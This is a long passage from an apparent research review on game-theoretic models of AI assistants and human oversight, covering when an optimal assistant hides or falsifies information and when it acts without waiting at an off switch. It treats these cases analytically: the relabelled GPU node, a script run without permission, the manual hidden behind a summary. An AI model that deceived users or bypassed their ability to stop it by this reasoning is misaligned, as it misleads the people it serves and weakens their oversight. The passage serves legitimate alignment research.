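The human needs no special understanding to benefit from the filter, because she can install any version on the list as if the list were unfiltered. Emmons and colleagues define two kinds of simple behaviour that describe her here. She *observes naively*, taking what she sees at face value. Formally, her policy is a best response to some assistant policy that does not interfere at the action level. She also *acts naively*, meaning that when her choice has no effect on the state of the world, she takes the option with the best immediate reward and doesn't use the choice to send a message.

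The proposition also claims that she behaves this way in *every* optimal pair, but the proof shows this for only one. The broader claim is false. In the two-version game, suppose the assistant always removes version 1, and removes version 2 when it is incompatible. The human installs version 1 if the list is empty and version 2 otherwise. If version 2 is listed, it is usable. If the list is empty, version 2 is unusable, so version 1 must be usable. This pair also succeeds in all seven states, but the human is not taking the list at face value. If an assistant that removed nothing showed her a list with only version 1, she would try to install version 2.

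The main result still holds after this correction. Every optimal pair of policies involves interference, and in at least one of them the interference helps a human who does not suspect it. The assistant has to interfere because removing entries is its only way to tell her anything. If it could write "install version 2", it could leave the list alone. The next section looks at how far such messages remove the need to interfere.

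### One removal and a rule for removing

This result seems to conflict with the theorem about free information. The full list contains every entry in the filtered list, yet the human does better with the filtered list.

The theorem compares a signal with a garbling of it, but the filtered list is not a garbling of the full one. The human could turn the full list into the filtered list only by deleting the incompatible versions, and she doesn't know which those are. In the two states used in the proof above, the full list is the same, so any garbling of it would have the same distribution in both. But the filtered list shows version 1 in one state and version 2 in the other.

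She can reproduce a fixed removal, such as deleting version 2 every time. As with the thermometer, she learns more from the filter once she knows its rule, because a gap in the list then means that the version is unavailable or incompatible. Emmons and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.7 that every POAG has an optimal policy pair without policy-level interference.

Repeating the argument for single actions does not prove this, because the process may never stop when the assistant can randomise. In that argument, we start with an optimal pair, replace the assistant's rule with a more informative one that has the same effects, and let the human garble the difference away. With single actions this has to stop, because there are finitely many of them and each replacement is strictly more informative than the last. An assistant that can randomise has infinitely many rules to choose from. For example,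 it might show her a true reading half the time and a blank otherwise, then three quarters of the time, then seven eighths, and so on, with each rule more informative than the one before.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the sequence by going straight to the end of it. They measure how uncertain the human is about the state by the entropy of her belief,

$$H(P)=-\sum_s P(s)\log P(s),$$

which is zero when she is certain and highest when she considers all states equally likely. For each time step in turn, they hold the players' earlier behaviour fixed and collect all the assistant rules that belong to some optimal continuation. From these they choose the rule that leaves her with the lowest entropy on average after her next observation. Such a rule exists because expected reward and entropy both change smoothly with the rule. The collection therefore includes its own limits, and a continuous function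 on a closed and bounded set has a minimum. In the example of the blanks, the limit is the rule that always shows the reading.

It remains to show that no rule with the same effects is more informative than the chosen one. A strictly more informative signal always leaves lower entropy on average. If it didn't, it would tell the human nothing about the state beyond what the less informative signal does, so she could simulate it from the less informative one, and the two would be equally informative. A more informative rule within the collection would therefore have lower entropy than the minimum, which is impossible. A more informative rule outside the collection is also impossible, because the human could garble its signal and get the same reward as before, so the rule would be part of an optimal continuation and would belong to the collection.

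The entropy calculation assumes that the human acts completely at random. Every state that any human behaviour could bring about then has a nonzero probability, so a difference between two rules in any of those states affects the entropy. The proof uses the same garbling step as before, so it also needs the condition about the assistant's own observations. Without that condition, the two-server game is a counterexample to this theorem as well. The version-list game meets the condition because the assistant sees which versions are compatible whatever it does.

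The two-version game shows what kind of policy the proof selects. The human starts with 2.81 bits of uncertainty about the seven states, and how much remains depends on which rule the assistant follows.

| What the assistant does | What the human does | Successes | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows everything | Installs any listed version | 6 of 7 | 1.25 bits |
| Removes incompatible versions | Installs any listed version | 7 of 7 | 1.36 bits |
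| Removes incompatible versions, but empties the list if only version 1 is compatible | Installs any listed version, or version 1 if the list is empty | 7 of 7 | 0.97 bits |
| Shows everything, but empties the list if version 2 is incompatible | Installs version 2 if listed, otherwise version 1 | 7 of 7 | 0.86 bits |

The plain filter leaves the human slightly more uncertain about the whole state than the full list does, but it is more useful because it settles the one thing she needs to know. The proof would select a rule like the one in the last row. She can receive only four different lists, and there are seven equally likely states, so any rule leaves her with at least 0.86 bits of uncertainty about the state.

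The table also shows that the plain filter interferes at the policy level, if only because it never uses the empty list to convey anything. Emmons and colleagues write that it interferes only at the action level. That is right if the only alternative is showing everything, since neither of those two signals is a garbling of the other. But the policy-level definition compares the filter with every rule that has the same effects, including the one in the third row. Under that rule, a human who reads an empty list as "only version 1" recovers the filtered list exactly. She also learns more, because an empty list tells her that version 2 is incompatible, whereas a filtered list with only version 1 on it might mean that version 2 was unavailable.

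Theorem 4.7 still holds for this game, but it is less reassuring than it may seem, because a policy without policy-level interference can be a code that the human has to know in advance. In the last row, an empty list means "install version 1", but a person who had not learned the code would probably conclude that nothing was available. The plain filter interferes at the policy level, but it works for anybody, without a code to learn.

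### Information in games where interests differ

Economists had long known that the theorem about free information fails when several people make decisions. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) illustrate this in *Value of information in noncooperative games* with two firms that make the same product. For example, suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the total amount produced. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now let one firm choose first and the other see its choice. The leader makes 6 units because it knows the follower will see this and cut back. The follower's best reply is 3 units. The leader earns 18 and the follower 9, so the extra information lowers the follower's profit by 7.

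The follower would like to ignore what it has seen and make 4 units anyway, but it can't make the leader believe it will, because once the leader has made 6, the follower does better by making 3 than 4.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to the usual reading of such examples because it compares equilibria of two different games, since the leader also behaves differently when it knows that the follower is watching. He places both situations inside one larger game and proves that a player cannot end up worse off in equilibrium when its own information improves and everyone else's stays the same. On this view, the follower loses because the leader knows that it is being watched.

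Public information can also make everyone worse off. Suppose two farmers each value $x$ tonnes of crop at $\sqrt{x}$. They know that one of their fields will yield 4 tonnes and the other nothing, with equal chances. If neither knows whose crop will fail, both will agree to split the harvest equally, which gives each a value of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. If a public forecast reveals which field will fail before they agree, the farmer with the good field will refuse to share. Each farmer's expected value before the forecast is then only $\tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$.

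Emmons and colleagues credit Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) with the general point that common knowledge can leave all players worse off when their interests compete. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* studies an outsider, the "maven", who takes no part in a game but holds information that matters to the players. It examines which outcomes he can make the only equilibrium of the resulting game by choosing what to tell them. Like the assistant with the version list, the maven influences others by controlling what they learn, but the assistant receives the same reward as the person it influences.

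More information cannot lower the best result that two players with the same payoff can reach, because they can agree to ignore it and do what they did before. Unlike the leading firm, neither has a reason to exploit what the other knows. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, in *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information*, extend this result to a wider class of games, in which one combination of payoffs is the best available for every player. No equilibrium that the players could reach with less information is better for any of them than that combination. The class includes games with identical payoffs, and also games where payoffs differ but the players agree on the best outcome.

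The version published in 2003, *Positive value of information in games*, adds a converse. If no single outcome in a range of possible payoffs is best for everyone, some game with that range has a player who does better in an equilibrium with less information than in any equilibrium with more. The guarantee therefore depends on the players agreeing about the best outcome, and it may not cover an assistant whose goals differ from the human's.

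Even with a shared reward, the guarantee applies only to the best equilibrium. Better-informed players can still settle on a poor one, such as the one where the human never runs the experiment and the assistant never turns on logging.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, describe how far Blackwell's ranking extends beyond one person. No general ranking of information is possible for games, because new information can move the equilibrium in either direction. Rankings do exist for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) extended Blackwell's results to teams with a common payoff, and Emmons and colleagues describe that work as extending the analysis of Bassan and his co-authors to other notions of equilibrium.

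In both of those studies of shared interests, the players receive their information and then act once, at the same time, so nobody's action can change what another player observes. In a POAG, the assistant's action determines the human's next observation, and removing an entry from a list both destroys information and sends a message. If the players in the version-list game received their signals from outside, more information could never lower the best result they could reach. The full list does worse than the filtered one because showing it uses up the assistant's only chance to tell the human which versions are compatible.

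## Hiding information to learn what the human wants, and what open communication changes

In the version-list example, the assistant knew something the human needed. Only the human knows θ, though, so the assistant has to learn it from what she does. Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant may give her a false picture of her options so that her choice reveals a preference it would otherwise have missed. Their theorem about assistants without private information still applies here, so some optimal policy pair has no action-level interference. But that pair may require the human to behave in a way nobody would expect of a real person.

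### Acting naively

The human who simply installs a version from the filtered list *acts naively*, meaning that when her choice cannot affect the state of the world, she takes the option with the best immediate reward. Formally, she judges that reward using θ, her beliefs about the state, and some guess about the assistant's simultaneous action. Her choice may still affect what the assistant sees, but she doesn't sacrifice any immediate reward to influence it.

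The definition limits only what she gives up. If two options are equally good, she may take either, so her choice can convey a message without any loss. This matters later, when the players have a communication channel.

Observing naively is different from acting naively. A person can take everything on her screen at face value and still pick a worse option to signal something to the assistant.

### A false choice between two nodes

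Emmons and colleagues give the example of a human who has a job to run on a computing cluster and picks one of two nodes. A node may be built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs may come from AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about the brand, but the assistant knows neither preference. It can alter the description she sees, so that two CPU nodes look like one GPU node and one CPU node, and then watch which she picks. Later it has to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her without asking.

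In the later choice, the right type of node is worth 10 and the wrong type is worth 0. Her own pick is worth at most 1. Suppose that both nodes on offer are in fact CPU nodes, one of each brand, and that her two preferences are independent, each equally likely to go either way. Suppose also that later rewards count in full and that the assistant learns only from her pick.

If the assistant describes the nodes truthfully, a human who acts naively picks her favourite brand and earns 1. Her pick doesn't show whether she wants a GPU or a CPU, so the assistant guesses and earns 5 on average, for a total of 6.

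If the assistant shows her a GPU node and a CPU node, she picks the type she prefers. She gets a CPU node of a brand she did not choose, which is her favourite half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5. But the assistant now knows which type she wants and earns 10 later, for a total of 10.5. The false display loses 0.5 now and gains 5 later.

The gain depends on how little the assistant knew beforehand. If it can already guess her preferred type with probability $p$, and the later choice is worth $W$, the false display is better when

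$$(1-p)\,W > 0.5.$$

With $W = 10$, an assistant that is more than 95% sure of the human's preference should describe the nodes truthfully. An assistant should also do so if its later choice matters no more than her current one.

The trick would work even on a human who knew about it. Suppose that half the time the choice is between a GPU node and a CPU node, and the assistant labels both truthfully. The other half of the time there are two CPU nodes, and it labels one of them "GPU" at random. She knows the "GPU" label is false half the time, but if she wants a GPU node, the node with that label is still worth 0.75 to her on average, while the other is worth at most 0.5. Following the labels is therefore her best reply to the assistant's policy, and that policy is the assistant's best reply to her.

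This is interference at the policy level as well as the action level. Even when she knows the rule, she can't tell a real GPU node from a relabelled one, which she could have done with the true description. She could produce the false display herself by scrambling the true one.

### The same answer in code

In the optimal pair without action-level interference, the assistant describes the two CPU nodes truthfully and the human uses her pick to signal her preference. Regardless of the two nodes' brands, she takes node 1 if she prefers GPU nodes and node 2 if she prefers CPU nodes. The pick earns 0.5 on average and the later choice earns 10, so the total is again 10.5.

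The proof of the earlier theorem produces this strategy. The human receives the true description, pretends that it showed a GPU node and a CPU node, and makes the choice she would have made in that case. This is demanding, because half the time she has to take the brand she likes less. She and the assistant must also agree beforehand on what each node stands for. If the assistant expects her to follow this code and she just picks a brand, it will infer a preference from her choice and be right only half the time.

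Emmons and colleagues state this as Proposition 5.2: there is a POAG in which, in every optimal policy pair, the human does not act naively, the assistant interferes at both levels, or both. There is also an optimal pair with a naive human and an interfering assistant. To reach 10.5, the assistant must learn the human's preferred type, so her pick has to depend on that type alone. A naive human who sees a truthful description of two CPU nodes picks by brand instead. So either she must stop acting on her immediate interest or the assistant must change what she sees.

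The proposition shows that if an assistant must do as well as possible with a person who makes ordinary choices, it has a reason to hide information so that some of those choices reveal what the person wants. It does not show that a helpful assistant has to deceive a perfectly rational human, who can use a code to communicate their preferences.

### Why the assistant does not ask

In the formal game, the human can't answer questions because her only action is to pick a node. Even if the assistant wrote "do you prefer GPU nodes?" on her screen, it would learn only which node she picked. That is why Proposition 5.2 still holds when the assistant can send her any message.

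Emmons and colleagues agree that asking is reasonable when the assistant has one decision to make, but they have in mind an assistant that makes many, for which asking each time would be cumbersome. Whether the assistant should ask therefore depends on how burdensome the questions are. If answering were no burden, the human would say which type she prefers and still take her favourite brand, and the pair would earn 11.

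| What happens with two CPU nodes | Her pick | Later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful description, she picks a brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False description, she picks a type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Truthful description, she picks in code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Truthful description, she also answers a free question | 1 | 10 | 11 |

If the time and annoyance of a question lower her payoff by $c$, asking earns $11 - c$ and beats the false display whenever $c$ is below 0.5. Having many decisions does not change this comparison. If they all depend on one preference, a single answer settles them. If each depends on a different preference, the assistant needs many questions, but it would otherwise need many false displays, each of which makes a choice worse. Interference is better only when a question bothers her more than getting the wrong node does.

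In practice, the assistant can also learn without altering anything. If she schedules jobs often, some of her real choices will be between a GPU node and a CPU node, and the assistant can watch those.

### What a free channel changes

Emmons and colleagues add a communication channel to the game. At each step, the sender attaches a message to its action, and the other player receives the message with its next observation. Sending a message doesn't reduce the reward or affect the world. The sender has enough different messages to report anything it might have observed.

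By Theorem 4.5, any POAG with a communication channel from the assistant to the human has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant does not interfere at the action level and the human observes naively. In the version-list example, the assistant could replace the filter with ten yes-or-no marks, one per version.

The proof starts from an optimal pair of deterministic policies. It changes the assistant's policy so that the assistant reports everything it sees and replaces each interfering action with its more informative equivalent. From the reports, the human can work out what the assistant would have done under the old policy, and the rest of the proof is the same as for an assistant without private information. The argument requires the previous section's condition that the replacement not change what the assistant sees. In the two-server game, a message from the assistant would come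 too late to help.

That channel does not help in the cluster example, where the human holds the information that the assistant lacks. Theorem 5.3 therefore assumes channels in both directions. With both channels, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the human is naive and assumes the assistant is honest, and the assistant does not interfere at either level.

Emmons and colleagues give no proof of this theorem, but the idea follows from the earlier ones. The human reports θ and everything she sees. Since no message directly affects the reward, a naive human can send the informative one. Her other actions no longer need to convey information, so she can choose them for their immediate reward. The assistant reports what it sees, as in Theorem 4.5, and has no reason to set up a choice just to learn her preferences. The channel must be able to carry θ as well as her observations, though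 the formal definition does not require this.

As worded, the theorem is also too strong. Suppose one of two servers has crashed and neither player knows which. Restarting the right server earns a reward of 1, and the human can first run a diagnostic that identifies it but reduces the reward by 0.1. The diagnostic changes nothing in the world, so a naive human never runs it, and the pair restarts a server at random for an average reward of 0.5. With the diagnostic, they would earn 0.9. A communication channel doesn't help, because neither player knows which server crashed. The theorem needs the further assumption that the human never has to give up immediate reward to observe something.

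Emmons and colleagues raise two practical objections to their own results on communication. Reading a message takes the human time and effort, and the players may misunderstand each other. Even a tiny penalty for reading gives the assistant a reason to filter the version list again, because filtering already earns the maximum without a message. In the cluster example, asking can still be better despite small losses. If answering reduces the payoff by $c$ and the assistant misreads her answer with probability $\varepsilon$, asking earns $11 - c - 10\varepsilon$. When $c = 0$, asking beats the false display as long as the assistant misreads fewer than one answer in twenty. Because of these two problems, Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even where the assistant can send text messages.

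### Why sharing everything makes the game easier

Open communication also makes a good policy easier to find, because a POAG in which the players share everything is in effect a POMDP. Suppose instead that the players can't communicate and each has made ten private yes-or-no observations. Each player then has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible private histories, and a joint plan must specify what each player will do after each of their histories. With two actions to choose from, a single player has $2^{1{,}024}$ possible plans for a single step.

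If the players report everything, they share the whole history except each player's latest observation, which is still private because messages arrive one step late. Each player's plan then specifies one action for each of the two possible values of that observation, which makes four possible plans per player and sixteen pairs. The planner still has to track a belief about the hidden state, as in any POMDP.

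Exact methods still cannot solve large POMDPs. But communication removes reasons for the assistant to interfere with what the human observes, and it makes it easier to find a policy that avoids this.

### An assistant that does not wait for permission

When the human and the assistant can communicate freely and without limit, the assistant has little reason to hide information. Limiting how much they can communicate can have unexpected effects, and the clearest results concern whether the assistant lets the human stop it.

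In the off-switch game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an assistant can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the assistant off. Both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows whether the action is good for her. If she is rational, the assistant loses nothing by waiting, because she will switch it off only if the action is harmful.

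That reasoning assumes the human knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player a private observation. In one of its examples, the human wants to delete some files, and her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant has a script that is either legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0. Only the human knows the version, and only the assistant knows which kind of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the script has these payoffs:

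| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the script is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, she has to judge by the version alone. She refuses on 1.0, where the script is worth −1 on average, and agrees on 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The pair's average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Suppose the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. She still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The pair earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which Garber and colleagues show is the best possible without messages. So an assistant that shares a rational human's goals sometimes acts without giving her the chance to stop it. One time in four, this causes a small harm that she would have prevented if she had known about the code.

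Waiting also conveys information here, as a missing entry on the filtered list does. The assistant waits only when it has modern code, so she can infer from a request for permission that its code is modern.

If the assistant could send her one yes-or-no message saying which code it had, it could wait every time, and she would run the script in exactly the two cases where it works. Together they would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2 on average. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can report its whole observation, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits.

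They also prove that if the human can report her whole observation, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never waits. In the file example, she could send the version number and leave the decision to the assistant, and the pair would again earn 2. When each can report their whole observation to the other, both arrangements are optimal, so the payoff gives no reason to prefer the one that keeps her in control. A designer who wants the off switch to work has to specify that separately.

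### When a little communication reduces deference

When communication is possible but limited, having more messages available never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach, but Garber and colleagues prove that it can make the assistant wait less often. For any number of available messages, there is a game in which adding one more changes the assistant's best behaviour from always waiting to almost never waiting.

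A small extension of the file example shows how. Suppose there are three scripts, X, Y and Z, and three versions of the operating system, with all nine combinations equally likely. The payoffs for running the script are:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +4 | −2 | +4 |
| Version 2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| Version 3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

Without messages, the assistant should always wait. The human agrees on versions 1 and 2 and refuses on version 3, and the payoffs over the nine combinations add up to 12. Running X without asking would lower the total to at most 11, because she would have a harder time judging Y and Z.

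If the assistant can send one yes-or-no signal, it can still wait every time and use the signal to separate Z from the other two scripts, for a total of 14. It does better by running X without asking, which earns 7, and using the signal to separate Y from Z, which earns 4 each, for a total of 15. The assistant now bypasses her a third of the time because the signal is most valuable where a mistake is most likely, and X is safe enough to run unseen. With three signals, it can name the script, wait every time and earn 16.

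Better information for the human can have the same effect. In another variant by Garber and colleagues, she sees either the first digit of the version number or the whole number. When she sees only the first digit, the assistant waits, whichever kind of code it has. When she sees the whole number, the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

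These results show that payoff and deference can move in opposite directions, even in a model that favours deference, where the human and the assistant have identical goals, the human is rational, and asking her does not reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues model only one interaction, so nothing she learns from an unapproved action can affect later interactions.

### When the human does not believe the warning

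A communication channel helps only if the human treats what comes through it as evidence. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores the assistant's behaviour when forming her beliefs, so she learns nothing from a request for permission. With such a human, more information can lower the payoff, and the assistant may prefer that she see less. They compare this to the interference that Emmons and colleagues describe.

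In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) works out the loss that such disbelief causes. In this game, only the human knows her preferences, and only the AI knows the quality of the action it proposes. The AI either goes ahead or asks. If it asks, the human either trusts it and lets the action proceed, or steps in.

Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors may show that the shelf bracket is about to give way, which the floor operator cannot see. She puts the chance of a bad bracket at 30%. The grab is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so on her information it is worth

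$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49.$$

Because 49 is positive, she would let the grab go ahead even if the robot asked, as long as she did not take the question as a sign of danger. Asking would therefore lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision. The robot foresees this, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

If both understood that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe, she would know from the question to stop the grab. Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to have these preferences or to want the grab whether or not the shelf is safe. Asking only when the shelf is unsafe then improves on always going ahead by an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per round.

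Tong calls the range of cases like this one a "slab" of avoidable harm. It covers every case where the robot thinks it likely enough that the human would want to stop a dangerous grab, but her estimate of the danger is too low for her to step in. In the example, the robot's threshold is about 12% (100/840) and hers is about 34% (430/1,270). When she believes the signal, her threshold no longer matters, because she steps in only when warned. Tong concludes that an interface should make questions credible, for example by keeping them rare.

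Over repeated rounds, the harm can shrink even without an agreed signal. The operator may learn from accidents, or the robot may ask a question she will ignore this round so that she knows about the danger in the next. Tong shows that asking in this way is better than always going ahead if the robot's estimate exceeds its one-round threshold divided by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, this cutoff is about 13%.

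Tong does not compare the signal with learning from accidents, and in the warehouse example the signal adds nothing. One grab from an unsafe shelf raises her estimate above 34% whatever happens, because even the mildest outcome is twice as likely with a bad bracket as with a sound one. She learns as fast from the accident as she would from the ignored question, and asking the question loses 100 more. Only a warning that she believes at once prevents the first accident.

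### A person who reasons one step ahead

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* offers a model between two extremes, the human who acts naively and the human who keeps to a secret code. It starts with a person who works as if she were alone, and a "literal" robot that interprets her actions on that assumption. A person who is trying to teach the robot then chooses her actions based on how the literal robot would interpret them, and a "pragmatic" robot expects her to do so.

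The paper's example is a building task. Two blocks are stacked, the person places a third, and the robot places the fourth. One possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot assigns the first shape a probability of only 10%. If the person wants that shape and places her block at the side, the literal robot raises its estimate to just 18%, because people building the other shape would place a block there half the time. It then puts its own block on top, which ruins her shape. Placing her block on top would ruin it too, so she can't get the shape she wants.

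The teaching person notices that, for the second shape, placing the block on top leaves the literal robot with no doubt, while placing it at the side leaves a little doubt. If that robot sometimes errs, the top is slightly better. So a block on top comes to mean the second shape, and a block at the side comes to mean the first. The pragmatic robot expects this and always builds the right shape. The person and robot don't need to agree on this code, because it develops from what a person working alone would do.

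This human is more believable than one who has memorised an arbitrary code. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves its theorem only for games where she loses nothing by signalling, and in the cluster example she loses half a point on average. The chain also can't start in that example if her preferences are independent, because the literal robot learns nothing about GPUs from her choice of brand. The teaching person therefore can't influence it and picks her favourite brand too.

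A slight correlation would be enough for the human to start signaling through her choice of brand. Suppose 60% of people who want GPU nodes prefer Intel, and 60% of people who want CPU nodes prefer AMD. A literal robot, which assumes she picks the brand she prefers, guesses "GPU" when she picks Intel. A GPU user who prefers AMD therefore picks Intel, because she loses 1 and gains 10. With a truthful display, the pair earns 10.6 on average.

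Whether real people reason this way is an open question. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* validates the method by calculation in the block task, without human participants. Garber and colleagues cite experiments on games in which players cannot coordinate beforehand. People in these games usually reason at the first or second level. A first-level player treats the others as acting at random. The person who works as if alone is roughly at the first level, and the person who teaches is about two levels higher.

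The pragmatic robot can do worse than the literal one if it wrongly assumes that the person is signaling. Suppose the person in the block task works as if alone, and the first shape again has a probability of 10%. The literal robot always builds the second shape and is right 90% of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right when she wants the first shape. But when she wants the second, she places her block at the side half the time, and the robot mistakes that for a signal that she wants the first, so it is right only 55% of the time overall. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* acknowledges the dispute over such errors and responds that the pragmatic robot gives the person more control over the outcome, but she has that control only if she knows how the robot will interpret her moves.

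## Hiding information to prevent human mistakes

In the version-list and cluster examples, the assistant hides information because one player knows something the other needs to know. Emmons and colleagues also describe a reason to hide information that applies even when both players know the same things. A person who knows what her options are worth can still pick the worse one, and how often she does may depend on what she has just read. An assistant may therefore hide information from her to help her choose better.

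### A person who sometimes picks the worse option

Emmons and colleagues model such a person as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that she chooses better options more often but not always. If option $a$ is worth $U(a)$ to her, she picks it with probability

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}.$$

The parameter β is positive and sets how reliable her choices are. When β is close to 0 she chooses almost at random, and when it is very large she almost always takes the best option. With only two options, whose values differ by $d$, she picks the better one with probability

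$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}.$$

She makes mistakes most often when the gap in value between the two options is small, which is when they matter least. At β = 1, she picks the better option 73% of the time if the gap is 1, 98% of the time if it is 4, and 99.9% of the time if it is 7.

In a POAG, $U(a)$ is the expected total reward from the current step onward, given what the human has observed and both players' policies. Her beliefs are therefore correct and account for the mistakes she will make later, so her only errors are in choosing an action.

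The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system has a certain energy. In choice theory, the formula goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who assumed in 1959 that a person's odds of picking one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. Each option then has a fixed positive weight, and the person picks it with probability proportional to that weight. Writing the weights as $e^{\beta U}$ gives the formula. The economist Daniel McFadden used it in 1973 to analyse data on people's choices. In models like his, a person adds a random amount to the value of each option and picks the one with the highest total, which gives the formula if the random amounts follow one particular distribution.

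A more recent derivation starts from limited effort. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, describe a person with a default habit $q$, a set of probabilities with which she would choose if she gave the matter no thought. Departing from the habit takes effort, so she picks the probabilities $p$ that maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-\frac{1}{\kappa}D(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ has moved from $q$, and a larger κ means that she invests more effort. The solution is $p(a)\propto q(a)\,e^{\kappa U(a)}$. If her habit treats all options alike, this is the Boltzmann rule with κ in place of β.

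### The manual and the summary

In an example by Emmons and colleagues, a person has to run a terminal command with one of two flags. One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. Each flag is equally likely to be the better one. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better flag.

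If she reads the summary, she knows that the better flag is worth 4 on average. At β = 1 she then earns

$$4\times\frac{e^4}{e^4+1}\approx 3.928.$$

If she reads the manual, she sees a gap of 7 half the time and a gap of 1 otherwise, and earns

$$\frac12\times 7\times\frac{e^7}{e^7+1}+\frac12\times\frac{e}{e+1}\approx 3.862.$$

A perfect chooser would earn 4 with either page. With the summary, she loses 0.072 of this, because she picks the wrong flag about 1.8% of the time and each error loses 4 on average. With the manual, she loses 0.138, nearly all of it when the gap is 1, because she then knows that little is at stake and picks the wrong flag 27% of the time. With the summary, she treats this small decision as if it were worth 4.

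Choosing the summary is interference because both pages have the same effect on the world and on immediate reward, and the human could produce the summary from the manual by crossing out the values.

The result depends on β:

| β | Summary | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.26 |
| 0.77 | 3.82 | 3.83 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 1.3 | 3.98 | 3.89 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

The two pages are equally good at β ≈ 0.774. Below that, the manual is better, so, perhaps surprisingly, the assistant has a reason to hide the details only from a fairly reliable person. A very erratic person responds only to a large visible gap between the options, and the manual shows her one when the choice matters most.

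The curvature of her payoff explains the switch. With two options whose values differ by $d$, her expected payoff exceeds the value of the worse option by $d/(1+e^{-\beta d})$. As a function of $d$, this curves upward until $\beta d$ reaches about 2.4, where she picks the better option about 92% of the time, and curves downward after that. The summary replaces the gaps of 1 and 7 with their average, which lowers her payoff where the function curves upward and raises it where the function curves downward. The manual is therefore better if she would be less than 92% reliable at every gap it might reveal, and the summary is better if she would be more than 92% reliable at every one. In the example, the manual is better for $\beta$ below 0.34 and the summary is better for $\beta$ above 2.4. Between those values, the two gaps fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the payoffs have to be calculated.

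The summary helps in this model because it hides how little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a manual page is more complicated and so easier to misinterpret, but the model doesn't represent complexity. If the manual were a single line reading "flag 1 is better, by 1", every number above would be the same.

### A game for every β

Emmons and colleagues use this example to prove that for every β there is a POAG in which neither player has private information, yet an assistant acting optimally with a Boltzmann-rational human always interferes at both the action and the policy level (Proposition 6.3).

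In the example, both players see whichever page the assistant opens, so neither knows more than the other. The proof uses the fact that β and the rewards appear in the formula only as a product. Dividing β by ten has the same effect on her choices as dividing all the rewards by ten. For a person with β = 0.1, the example works if the better flag is worth 10 or 70 instead of 1 or 7. The proposition is compatible with the threshold of 0.774 because, in any one game, the incentive may exist for some people and not for others, but for every Boltzmann-rational person there is some game in which it exists.

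The theorem that an assistant without private information never needs to interfere does not apply here, because it assumes that the human plays optimally. An optimal human who gets the manual can ignore the exact values and act as if she had read only the summary. A Boltzmann-rational human responds to everything she knows, so she becomes careless once she has read that the gap is 1. A communication channel doesn't help either, because it removes the need to hide information when that need comes from a player's missing information, and here neither player is missing any.

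The incentive shrinks quickly as the human becomes more reliable. At β = 5, the summary is better by only about 0.003. The incentive disappears if she is perfectly reliable, since she then earns 4 from either page.

To use this result, an assistant would have to know the person's reliability, β. The summary's greatest advantage, near β = 1.3, is about 0.086. If the assistant shows the summary because it assumes β is near 1.3, and the person's β is really 0.25, she loses 0.34, about four times as much. Without good evidence about her reliability, showing the manual is the safer choice.

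Getting such evidence may have its own drawbacks. Zhu and colleagues study an assistant that proposes edits to a person, who accepts or rejects them. She is more likely to accept an edit that improves her work more, but less likely to accept a larger one, because large changes are harder to check. The assistant tries to learn how strongly an edit's size affects her decision. Small edits reveal little because she can check them easily, and enormous ones reveal little because she will almost surely reject them.

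The most informative edits lie in between, and Zhu and colleagues prove that she is always more likely to reject these than accept them. In their illustration, an edit at distance $t$ improves her work by $t$ and carries a burden of $t^2/2$, so she is equally likely to accept or reject an edit at distance 2. The most informative edit is at a distance of about 3, where she accepts about 17% of the time. An assistant that offered only what she would accept would be slow to learn how much she can handle. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues' planning method did better than methods that ignore the difficulty of checking, as long as that difficulty was the main obstacle.

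### Small and large β in general

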